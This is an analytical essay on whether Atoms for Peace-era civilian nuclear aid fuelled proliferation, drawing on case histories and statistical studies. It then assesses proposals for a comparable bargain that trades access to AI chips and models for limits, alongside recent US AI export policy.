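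The most valuable civilian aid Pakistan received was probably training. Pakistani scientists studied at American laboratories from the 1950s onwards. The United States also supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor, and Canada a power station at Karachi. Both reactors were under safeguards, and nobody has shown that Pakistan took bomb material from them, but inspectors cannot track what people know. Munir Ahmad Khan, who had trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, took over Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1972 and directed much of its weapons work. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto launched the weapons programme that January, weeks after Pakistan had lost a war with India. The defeat gave Pakistan an obvious reason to want a bomb, independent of the training.

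Pakistan also got much more direct help. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan brought back centrifuge designs from his job at a Dutch engineering firm. China supplied highly enriched uranium, a bomb design and enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009). The IAEA's own aid may have contributed too. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) reports a former inspector's claim that all the uranium in the weapons programme came from sources the agency had helped to develop, but the claim rests on that one anonymous witness.

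### Israel's two reactors

Israel had a typical Atoms for Peace reactor at Nahal Soreq, which was small, American and subject to inspections. Israel made its bombs with plutonium from a different reactor, at Dimona, which France began building in the late 1950s outside any such programme. France also built an underground plant there to separate the plutonium. Kroenig adds that France provided a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests.

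Israel assured France, and later the United States, that Dimona was for peaceful purposes. International inspectors never checked this, and American visitors in the 1960s did not find the separation plant. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Nahal Soreq may have given some Israeli scientists useful experience, but the French government supplied almost everything a weapons programme needs.

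India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs, and Iran came close enough to cause decades of alarm. Because these countries were chosen for those outcomes, they cannot show how often civilian aid leads to a bomb. Researchers have therefore compared countries that received aid with countries that did not.

### What the statistical studies found

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and he concluded that no form of nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof".

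An agreement is only a rough measure of aid, since it may never be carried out. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Fuhrmann also adds up each country's agreements over time. Brown and Kaplow criticise this because it treats the benefits of aid as permanent.

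Kroenig was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). His own study covers only "sensitive" aid, which means help designing or building weapons, significant quantities of bomb material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He leaves out research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges. Twelve countries received sensitive aid between 1945 and 2000.

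Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a country without a bomb will acquire one in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he estimated that sensitive aid raised that chance by 711%, to about eight times what it would have been without aid. But only nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive aid. With so few cases, the estimate is very uncertain, and his published margin of error runs from about two to 28 times the risk. Of the twelve recipients, eight still have no bomb, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt.

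Brown and Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. They focused on projects connected with uranium, nuclear fuel and reactors, and left out those on medicine, farming and waste. The agency stopped helping countries to enrich uranium or separate plutonium after 1977, so most of this aid was fairly basic. A typical country had 0.7 such projects at a time. In their model, its chance of having a weapons programme in a given year is 0.14% with that number of projects and 0.75% with 4.1. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects adds 12 percentage points to the chance.

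The IAEA did not screen these projects very carefully. Brown and Kaplow cite an American audit of 1,565 projects that the US government had flagged for possible proliferation risk between 1998 and 2006. Only 3% of the descriptions that member states received contained more than a title.

Miller looked only at nuclear power. Countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. If only running reactors count, the order is reversed, with 0.17% for countries that had one and 0.25% for the rest. These percentages come from very few events, since the 0.17% represents one country starting a weapons programme and the 0.51% represents four.

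Miller found that, after controlling for wealth and industry, having a nuclear power programme raised a country's odds of seeking a bomb by about 40%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Heavy industry raised the odds about sevenfold. Countries with nuclear power were also not much more likely to succeed once they started, as four out of nine got a bomb, compared with three out of eight without it. His results are good evidence against a large effect, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

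The four studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they count different things:

| | What counts as aid or nuclear activity | Research reactors included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | Yes | More weapons programmes and more bombs |
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, bomb material, enrichment and separation plants | No | About eight times the risk of acquiring a bomb |
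| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects on uranium, fuel and reactors | Yes | More weapons programmes |
| Miller | Power reactors, running or under construction | No | No clear effect |

Atoms for Peace mostly provided research reactors and training, which Kroenig's and Miller's studies exclude. Kroenig's figure of 711% is therefore not an estimate of the harm done by Atoms for Peace, and Miller's failure to find a clear effect does not show that the programme was harmless. The studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow are more relevant, and both found a link between civilian nuclear assistance and proliferation.

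### States that want a bomb also seek aid

A link between aid and weapons programmes does not prove that aid caused them. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training, so it may end up with both the aid and the programme even if the aid makes no difference.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and that half of those 10 will start a weapons programme whether or not they get aid. The other 90 never will. Aid goes to 8 of the 10 that want a bomb and to 18 of the other 90. Of the 26 countries with aid, 4 start a weapons programme (about 15%), compared with 1 of the 74 without aid (about 1.4%). The rate is about eleven times higher among countries with aid, even though aid has no effect in this example.

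Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that are otherwise alike. Kroenig matched observations of countries that had received sensitive aid with those of similar countries that had not, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But he could match only on things he could measure, such as wealth and rivalries, and nobody has a yearly measure of how badly each government wanted a bomb. When he looked only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase in risk fell from 711% to 338%. This suggests part of the original figure came from comparing countries that wanted a bomb with countries that did not.

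Brown and Kaplow checked whether aid came before weapons programmes, as it should if it leads to them. They found some sign that countries had more IAEA projects three years before starting a weapons programme, though the result was only weakly significant. This is useful evidence, but the aid may still have come after a government began planning for a bomb, because planning can go on for years before any step that outsiders can date. Sweden, for example, set up its civilian programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb.

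Suppliers also choose whom to help, which can distort the results in either direction. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. An ally that feels protected may have little interest in a bomb, which would make aid look safer than it is. But France gave sensitive technology to Israel, and China gave it to Pakistan, partly because they were willing to see those countries get nuclear weapons. Such cases make technology look more decisive than it is, since those suppliers might have helped in other ways.

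### When dependence restrained a country

Miller explains his results by arguing that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign governments pay more attention to a country building large reactors, and most such countries import fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off.

He tested the point about attention with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking a bomb. American agencies underestimated 15% of the weapons programmes in countries with nuclear power and 52% of those in countries without it. But they also overestimated 48% of the programmes in countries with nuclear power, so they were not much more accurate about those countries and seem to have been more alarmed rather than better informed. The United States also imposed sanctions on countries seeking a bomb in 29% of the years when they had nuclear power and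 9% of the years when they did not.

Sweden is the best example of dependence. Its planners wanted reactors that would generate electricity and produce plutonium for bombs as a by-product. By the early 1960s this was difficult because the heavy water in their reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would violate the spirit of their agreement with Washington. They also found that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose such reactors, and the fuel came with American inspections. Sweden gradually became dependent on American technology and gave up its plans for the bomb. Unlike many countries that did the same, it had no formal alliance with the United States, so fear of losing an ally's protection is a less likely explanation. But there was also strong domestic opposition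 to the bomb, so dependence was probably only one of the causes.

Japan's nuclear industry developed a similar interest in restraint. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because the discussion could disrupt their plans to recycle spent fuel. In India, by contrast, Bhabha had lobbied for a bomb. A civilian nuclear establishment may therefore support or oppose a bomb, depending partly on how much trade it stands to lose. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build nuclear weapons.

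A supplier's influence worked only when the supplier was willing to use it. Miller notes that the United States never threatened sanctions against France and waived sanctions against India and Pakistan when other foreign policy goals took priority. South African leaders thought they would face sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about the bomb.

The threat of a cutoff also worked only if the loss would hurt. Losing the fuel for power stations can cripple an economy, but losing a training course or a research reactor's fuel does little harm. This may explain why the studies that cover research aid found a greater danger than Miller did. Atoms for Peace offered many countries a small reactor and training for their scientists, which provided some of the means for a bomb without making the country very dependent on its supplier.

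### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In *Asterisk*, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, describes a secret study behind Kennedy's warning. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow as the cost fell.

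Four of McNamara's eight countries eventually built a nuclear device, although South Africa later dismantled its six weapons. The large group of countries expected to follow them never did. Forecasters had assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the ability. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had weapons at the time, and their behaviour was a poor guide to what Sweden or Japan would do.

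The gap between 25 and nine shows that technical ability was a poor predictor of which countries would build a bomb. Miller cites data on 21 countries that developed plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium and never acquired nuclear weapons. The gap does not measure the success of any policy. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger, and his forecast may also have changed events by alarming governments enough to act.

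### Why so few countries built one

Cost helps explain why most poor countries have no bomb. Iraq spent billions of dollars trying to build one and failed, and heavy industry is one of the strongest predictors of proliferation in both Kroenig's study and Miller's. But Pakistan and North Korea built bombs with modest economies, while many rich countries chose not to try.

Many of those rich countries had an ally with nuclear weapons. In Kroenig's main model, having such an ally lowered the risk of acquiring a bomb by more than 80%, though the result was only weakly significant. But Brown and Kaplow found that after 1972, countries with a nuclear-armed ally were slightly more likely to have a weapons programme. Danger may affect both results, since a threatened country is more likely to want an ally as well as a bomb. The country's trust in its ally is probably what matters, and an alliance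 treaty is a crude measure of that trust.

Governments have also used force. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without the bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and bombed a Syrian one in 2007. After the 1981 attack, Iraq turned to secret enrichment, and according to Miller it was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments, though they may have discouraged others from starting weapons programs. CNAS and CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World* predicts that sanctions will become less effective as countries find ways around them and American financial dominance declines.

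The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to assess, because the countries most willing to give up the bomb were also the most willing to sign. Brown and Kaplow found no significant effect of joining it, but they warn that their model does not account for this. Robichaud calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". He gives more credit to later export controls and alliance guarantees, and perhaps most to the norm against acquiring the bomb that developed around the treaty. A norm could explain why so many countries stopped considering a bomb, but its effect is hard to distinguish from a lack of interest.

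Domestic politics led some countries to turn away from nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry after their military governments fell, and South Africa dismantled its weapons as apartheid was ending. One theory is that governments seeking foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would put both at risk. Kroenig found no support for this in his data, but with only nine cases of countries acquiring the bomb, he would probably have detected only a strong pattern.

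### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan are useful tests because both faced enemies and had the money and technical ability to build a bomb. Both started weapons programmes and later gave them up. Taiwan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and South Korea in 1975, but both worked on weapons while they were members, so their treaty commitment was not enough to stop them.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began the country's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. In 1975 South Korea arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies and made clear that the alliance was also at risk. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. Some weapons research seems to have continued until Park was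 assassinated in 1979, and his successor, who needed American support, dropped it.

Taiwan is a closer comparison to India. In 1969 Canada agreed to sell it a 40-megawatt research reactor of the same basic type as CIRUS. Unlike CIRUS, this reactor came with inspections, and in 1976 and 1977 the United States pressed Taiwan to stop all work on separating plutonium. According to an account Miller quotes, most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan stopped, but it secretly resumed some of the work in the 1980s, after the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

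India and Taiwan had very similar reactors, so the reactors cannot explain why India built a bomb and Taiwan did not. Taiwan had accepted inspections, imported its reactor fuel and relied on the United States to defend it against China. India had not agreed to inspections at CIRUS, could fuel the reactor with its own uranium and had no such protector. The comparison is good evidence that a supplier can stop a country that depends on it from building a bomb. But the United States threatened Taiwan's electricity supply and its defence at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much each threat mattered. Miller himself says the threat to withdraw protection played a key role in Taiwan and South Korea.

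These cases also weaken the idea that civilian aid creates restraint by itself. The United States had to find out what both governments were doing, confront them and, in Taiwan's case, intervene again a decade later. A later agreement with the United States required Taiwan to give up making nuclear fuel, as Cleary recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Miller advises against demanding this of every customer, because many could buy from Russia instead.

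### What can be concluded without a counterfactual

Civilian nuclear aid gave some states part of the means to build a bomb, although no one can test what would have happened during the Cold War without Atoms for Peace. India's first nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor it had received for peaceful purposes. Iran used an American reactor for secret experiments, and people trained in the United States helped run Pakistan's weapons programme.

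It is less certain how much difference this made. India built a larger plutonium-producing reactor in the 1980s, so without CIRUS it would probably still have tested a bomb, but later. Pakistan would have been slower without trained scientists, but it could hardly have succeeded without the stolen centrifuge designs, and Chinese help saved it much more work than the training did. In most of these cases, aid probably affected when a country built its first bomb more than whether it built one.

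There is less evidence that aid made countries want the bomb. China, Israel and Sweden were interested in weapons before they received most of their aid, and Pakistan decided to seek a bomb after a military defeat. According to Miller, only five of the countries that sought a bomb had started a nuclear power programme first. Fuhrmann's finding that aid is most dangerous when it goes to countries under threat is consistent with a more modest claim, that aid makes a bomb seem feasible to a government that already has a reason to want one.

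The evidence for influence is good for a few countries, all of which were friendly with the United States and needed something from it year after year. None of the studies can show whether that influence prevented more bombs than the aid made possible. Answering that would also require knowing how many of the countries that received American reactors would otherwise have found another supplier.

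## Proposals for an Atoms for Peace bargain over AI

Several writers have proposed that the United States, alone or with its allies, offer other countries access to AI in return for limits on dangerous uses of the technology. They disagree about what to share, which uses to limit and who should qualify. American export policy since January 2025 has also set terms for AI technology, but few resemble the promise countries made not to build weapons when they received American reactors.

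### Peaceful applications, then chips

In *AI for Peace*, a response to a call for ideas from a US commission on AI and national security, Roberts (2019) proposed sharing peaceful applications of AI, such as those for farming and medicine, with countries that joined global controls on military AI. Roberts was a political scientist at RAND who had worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a State Department adviser. The controls would begin as shared norms, such as requiring a human to take responsibility for any decision to kill and requiring that operators be able to switch a system off. Monitoring and inspection might follow. Roberts wanted rivals to take part. He did not say what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

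Roberts acknowledges that AI code is already too widely available for a treaty to ban its possession or transfer. That also weakens his offer, because a country that can buy or download farming software has little reason to accept inspections for it. He concludes from nuclear history that countries will limit a dangerous technology if they can expect peaceful benefits. But he also credits American protection of allies, and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan show how hard it is to separate the influence of protection from that of peaceful benefits.

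*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain based on AI chips, which are much harder to replace. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value in the AI chip supply chain, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wants these countries to use their position to deal with three problems: AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of it; the first countries to develop it could take most of the gains; and countries could loosen their safety rules to compete for AI investment.

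He proposes a commitment for each problem. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, using common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks, and leave models without dangerous capabilities to national law. They would monitor companies that provide large amounts of compute, to find anyone training a frontier model. The countries that gain most from AI would share its benefits with members that would otherwise gain little. Members would also work together to keep high-risk AI from nonmembers by protecting model weights against theft and controlling exports of chips, chipmaking equipment and perhaps large amounts of cloud computing. They might also build mechanisms into chips to block certain uses.

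O'Keefe thinks recipients should help design the benefits from the start, because their needs differ and many developing countries feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short. Recipients could choose subsidised access to models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. The benefits would have to be generous to make up for the burden of regulation and to compete with Chinese technological aid, which comes with fewer conditions.

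An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct violations. A country that did not comply would risk being expelled and losing frontier chips and models. That threat depends heavily on the powerful members, and the United States has a mixed record on stopping nuclear proliferation. It forced Taiwan to stop its nuclear weapons work but waived sanctions on Pakistan when it had other priorities.

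O'Keefe expects that the scheme could at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. COCOM only denied technology to rivals and gave nothing to countries that showed restraint. If members started with export controls and left benefit-sharing for later, they might never share the benefits that make the scheme a bargain.

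### What a country could keep after breaking the terms

O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could be destabilising. A country might accept chips and model weights, then break the agreement and keep them. He wants benefits that help recipients but are "robust to their defection", and admits that nobody has designed them yet.

A simple calculation shows why this is difficult. Let *b* be the value of access to a member each year, and *n* the number of years it would need to find a replacement. Let *k* be the share of the value it could keep after expulsion, and *p* the chance that others notice a violation and act on it. If breaking the terms is worth *g*, a government that cares only about these gains and losses will keep them when

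*p* × (1 − *k*) × *b* × *n* > *g*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that access is worth 10 a year to a country, replacing it would take five years, and breaking the terms is worth 30. If others are certain to notice a breach and can withdraw all access, the country expects to lose 50 by cheating, so it complies. Any one of three weaknesses can undo the bargain by cutting that loss below 30. If the country can keep chips and weights that preserve 60% of the value, it loses only 20. If the chance of being caught is only half, the expected loss is 25. If another supplier could replace the access within two years, the loss is at most 20.

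Cash would be the easiest benefit to stop, though a recipient would keep earlier payments and could spend them on chips. Access to a model on the supplier's servers is also easy to stop. Weights are the hardest to recover. Chips fall in between, because a country keeps the ones it has but needs new ones to stay near the frontier. The benefits that would give a recipient the most independence therefore often weaken the threat of expulsion the most.

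O'Keefe has other doubts. AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Nobody knows whether monitoring could work for AI at an acceptable cost. The scheme also needs a large budget, which arms control bodies have often struggled to get.

O'Keefe thinks it would work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. But a government might regulate a leading national company leniently for security reasons, or develop frontier AI itself, and it would probably be even less willing to restrain its own project. O'Keefe also leaves open whether only democracies could join. He writes that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened without China as a member. But by then China would have little need for what the scheme offers.

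### Offers from a coalition that expects to win

In 2024, Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner both invoked Atoms for Peace in plans for democracies to take the lead in the most powerful AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He wants close allies to join that effort, in an arrangement like the secret 1943 agreement in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

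Aschenbrenner would offer a much wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it to attack these countries. In return, the countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on dual-use applications. These terms are close to the treaty's, since countries would renounce a technology altogether. Aschenbrenner doesn't set out a procedure for violations. The promise not to attack would be especially hard to enforce, because he assumes that the coalition will have become far stronger than everyone else.

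Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a coalition of democracies that secures the AI supply chain, develops the technology quickly and keeps chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei loosely compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. He hopes that even adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. One difference is that Washington did not ask its nuclear partners, which included the Shah's Iran, to promote democracy.

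In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sets out more detailed terms without mentioning Atoms for Peace. Members of his proposed coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries and defend one another against hostile uses of it. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt protections for civil liberties. Democracies would join first, then other countries willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world. Amodei does not say how the coalition would expel a member. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so it is unclear who would decide whether a government's surveillance had gone too far.

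Both men combine an offer to share with an attempt to win. The offer may attract countries with no chance of leading in AI, but a rival has the same reason to distrust it that the Soviet Union had to distrust the Baruch Plan. A rival might accept if it had already fallen hopelessly behind. Until then, the prospect of facing a militarily superior coalition gives it a reason to develop AI faster.

### A treaty, an agency and a joint project

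*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a scheme called "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few great powers would keep the most advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. The scheme would not require the United States to defeat China first. The great powers would compensate other countries for going without the technology by giving them economic benefits, which could include access to models over the internet. Export controls and pressure from the great powers would make the other countries comply.

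Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that this kind of bargain is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong historical precedent. Great powers can accept it because it protects their lead, and inspectors can follow goods across borders more easily than they can check what a government does at home. They found no clear example of major powers agreeing to verified limits on developing a powerful weapon when they had no substitute for it. The ban on biological weapons is a poor counterexample because its main signatories already had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the Soviet Union violated it.

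NPT+ would come under pressure because countries outside the club would bear high economic costs, companies inside it would want to sell to them, and great powers would be tempted to make exceptions for their friends. COCOM gave way to a looser arrangement once the Cold War ended, which suggests that export controls weaken when the danger seems to recede. Hatz notes that schemes built on a club of advanced countries risk deepening global inequality, a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear order. Compensation also cannot stop the great powers from racing one another if each advance in AI brings new dangers and they still gain by taking them on. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that it is too soon to say whether NPT+, verified limits or an international monopoly would be the most workable.

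Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes several institutions and would use access to advanced chips to link them. Governments would supervise companies that train models with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that would rise over time. An International AI Agency would check national rules, promote research and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and AI companies would train frontier models in a joint project. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

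A country without a certificate would get no new advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also expects frontier training to remain extremely expensive. By 2030 a single training run could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He admits that the case for his plan would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient training methods or could spread training runs across many smaller sites.

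| | What countries would receive | What they would accept | Who could take part | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Peaceful applications | Controls on military AI | Any country that accepts the controls | Not specified |
| O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Safety regulation and joint export controls | Most countries, with China's place left open | Expulsion, and loss of frontier chips and models |
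| Aschenbrenner | Peaceful benefits and a promise of no attack | No superintelligence projects, and limits on dual-use AI | A broad group, including non-democracies | Not specified |
| Amodei, 2024 | Benefits of powerful AI | Support for promoting democracy | A growing group, eventually including adversaries | Not specified |
| Amodei, 2026 | Chips, economic benefits and mutual defence | Safety rules, civil liberties and joint export controls | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards | No procedure, but outsiders would get no chips |
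| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Economic benefits, such as model access | Doing without the most advanced AI | A few great powers inside the club, everyone else outside | Export controls and great-power pressure |
| Belfield | Advanced chips and a share of the benefits | Certified national regulation | Any certified country, with the joint project for allies | No imports of advanced chips |

### One agency to promote and control AI

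Belfield's agency would have the IAEA's dual mandate of promotion and control. Law and Ho (2023) ask whether such a mandate would suit AI in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*. They draw on the studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow that linked civilian nuclear aid to weapons programmes. According to Hatz, they point out that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and advise against copying any one existing institution.

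Assistance can spread the means to do harm, and an agency that both provides it and inspects how it is used also has conflicting incentives. Staff who run assistance projects want governments to welcome them, while inspectors sometimes have to refuse or accuse those governments. The United States had a similar conflict at home, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

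An AI agency that certified countries for chip imports could have an even greater conflict of interest. Refusing a certificate would undermine its own effort to bring AI to that country, so its staff would have a reason to be lenient. Having separate bodies certify countries and hand out benefits would reduce the problem, but only if the body handing out benefits had to respect the other's refusals.

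One argument for keeping the two missions together is that a pure inspectorate might have attracted far fewer members. Many governments joined the IAEA for the assistance, and several of them resented its controls. Historians still debate how the agency's leaders handled this. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 15-24* (2024), Kurosaki, a specialist on Japanese nuclear policy, questions how worried the leaders were about the agency's survival.

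Other critics doubt that an AI agency should resemble the IAEA at all. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that the two technologies are too different for the model to work well. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, wants governments to consider the model's limitations first, and Hatz lists him among those who stress the IAEA's difficulty in enforcing its rules. These objections count most against an agency that would have to inspect software. Only registering chips would be easier, but the agency would know less about how people used them.

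### What American policy has asked in return

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that covered AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models, but not open-weight models. The rule put few limits on chip sales to 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan. It continued to block most sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. It capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each, although small orders did not count towards the cap and companies that met American security standards could buy many more.

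A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington to align its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with American ones. The framework was therefore a form of conditional sharing, which offered more chips for closer cooperation and limited how much compute most countries could build up. Its main purpose was to keep chips and weights out of the wrong hands, and it did not require governments to renounce dangerous uses of AI or to regulate their own developers for safety.

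The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the terms. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The July 2025 executive order that created the American AI Exports Program has a different stated purpose, which is to spread American technology, standards and governance models around the world and to reduce dependence on AI from adversaries. It invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications for export, and offers them federal loans, guarantees and other support. The companies must comply with existing export controls, but the order requires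 no new promise from the buyer's government about weapons or safety.

Amodei criticises a similar approach in his 2026 essay, objecting to treating AI as trade policy with the aim to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". He thinks AI will become too important a source of military power for that. He heads a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in these decisions, though limiting exports would also lose his industry some customers.

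Washington can still set conditions in individual export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. These conditions help show where the chips are and who can use them, but they do not commit either government to limiting what it does with AI.

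The Pax Silica Declaration, which the United States and several partners signed in December 2025, covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the early members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The signatories intend to invest together, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The document is a political declaration rather than a treaty. It does not limit what members may develop, and it creates no inspectors or penalties.

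| | What the United States offers | Main condition | Limit on dangerous uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion framework, withdrawn in 2025 | Chips, with higher caps for cooperation | Security, and policies in line with American ones | Only indirectly, through caps on compute |
| American AI Exports Program | Complete packages of AI technology, with federal support | Compliance with existing export controls | None beyond those controls |
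| Pax Silica | Joint investment and more secure supplies | Protecting technology from countries of concern | None |

These policies are meant to win allies and market share more than to secure restraint. The same was partly true of Atoms for Peace, which American officials valued for the customers and allies it could win. But in the agreements of the 1950s, recipients promised not to use the technology for weapons and not to pass it on without permission. American AI policy has kept a version of the second promise and mostly left out the first. Washington has hardly asked countries to limit their own AI in return for access, so its policy is weak evidence about whether they would agree to do so.

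### The common argument as five premises

The proposals differ in detail, but most rely on roughly the same argument:

1. The leading country or coalition has something that others want and cannot soon get elsewhere.
2. It can separate safe uses of AI from dangerous ones, and share the first without the second.
3. It can monitor what it has shared and withdraw it.
4. Sharing does not itself spread the danger.
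5. Both sides will keep the terms.

If all five hold, offering access in return for limits should leave the world safer than refusing to share or sharing without conditions. Each could be only partly true, so the argument can be stronger for some kinds of benefit than for others.

The first premise is about demand as well as supply. O'Keefe and Belfield have good evidence that few companies can make the most advanced chips, but a government will accept limits only if it wants those chips more than it wants what the limits forbid. The monopoly must also last, because a country that expects to have a substitute in three years may agree to restrictions until then and leave. Roberts's offer of ordinary applications is weakest on this point, and Aschenbrenner's is strongest if superintelligence arrives and only one coalition has it.

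Proposals to share chips depend heavily on the second premise. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if the chips a normal economy needs are also good enough for advanced AI, a scheme to restrict them will be difficult or impossible to create. They prefer to give countries access to a model's services but not the model itself. A supplier can then refuse particular requests, although it still has to recognise which ones are dangerous. Sharing cash avoids the need to separate safe uses from dangerous ones, since the leader shares the profits of AI rather than the technology. But it would make the scheme much less like Atoms for Peace, and a government that wanted its own AI industry might find cash a poor substitute.

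The third premise requires both information and control. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it and can cut them off. A supplier that sends out the model's weights might know exactly where it sent them and still be unable to get them back. A supplier of chips has partial control because buyers need replacements, but only while the first premise holds.

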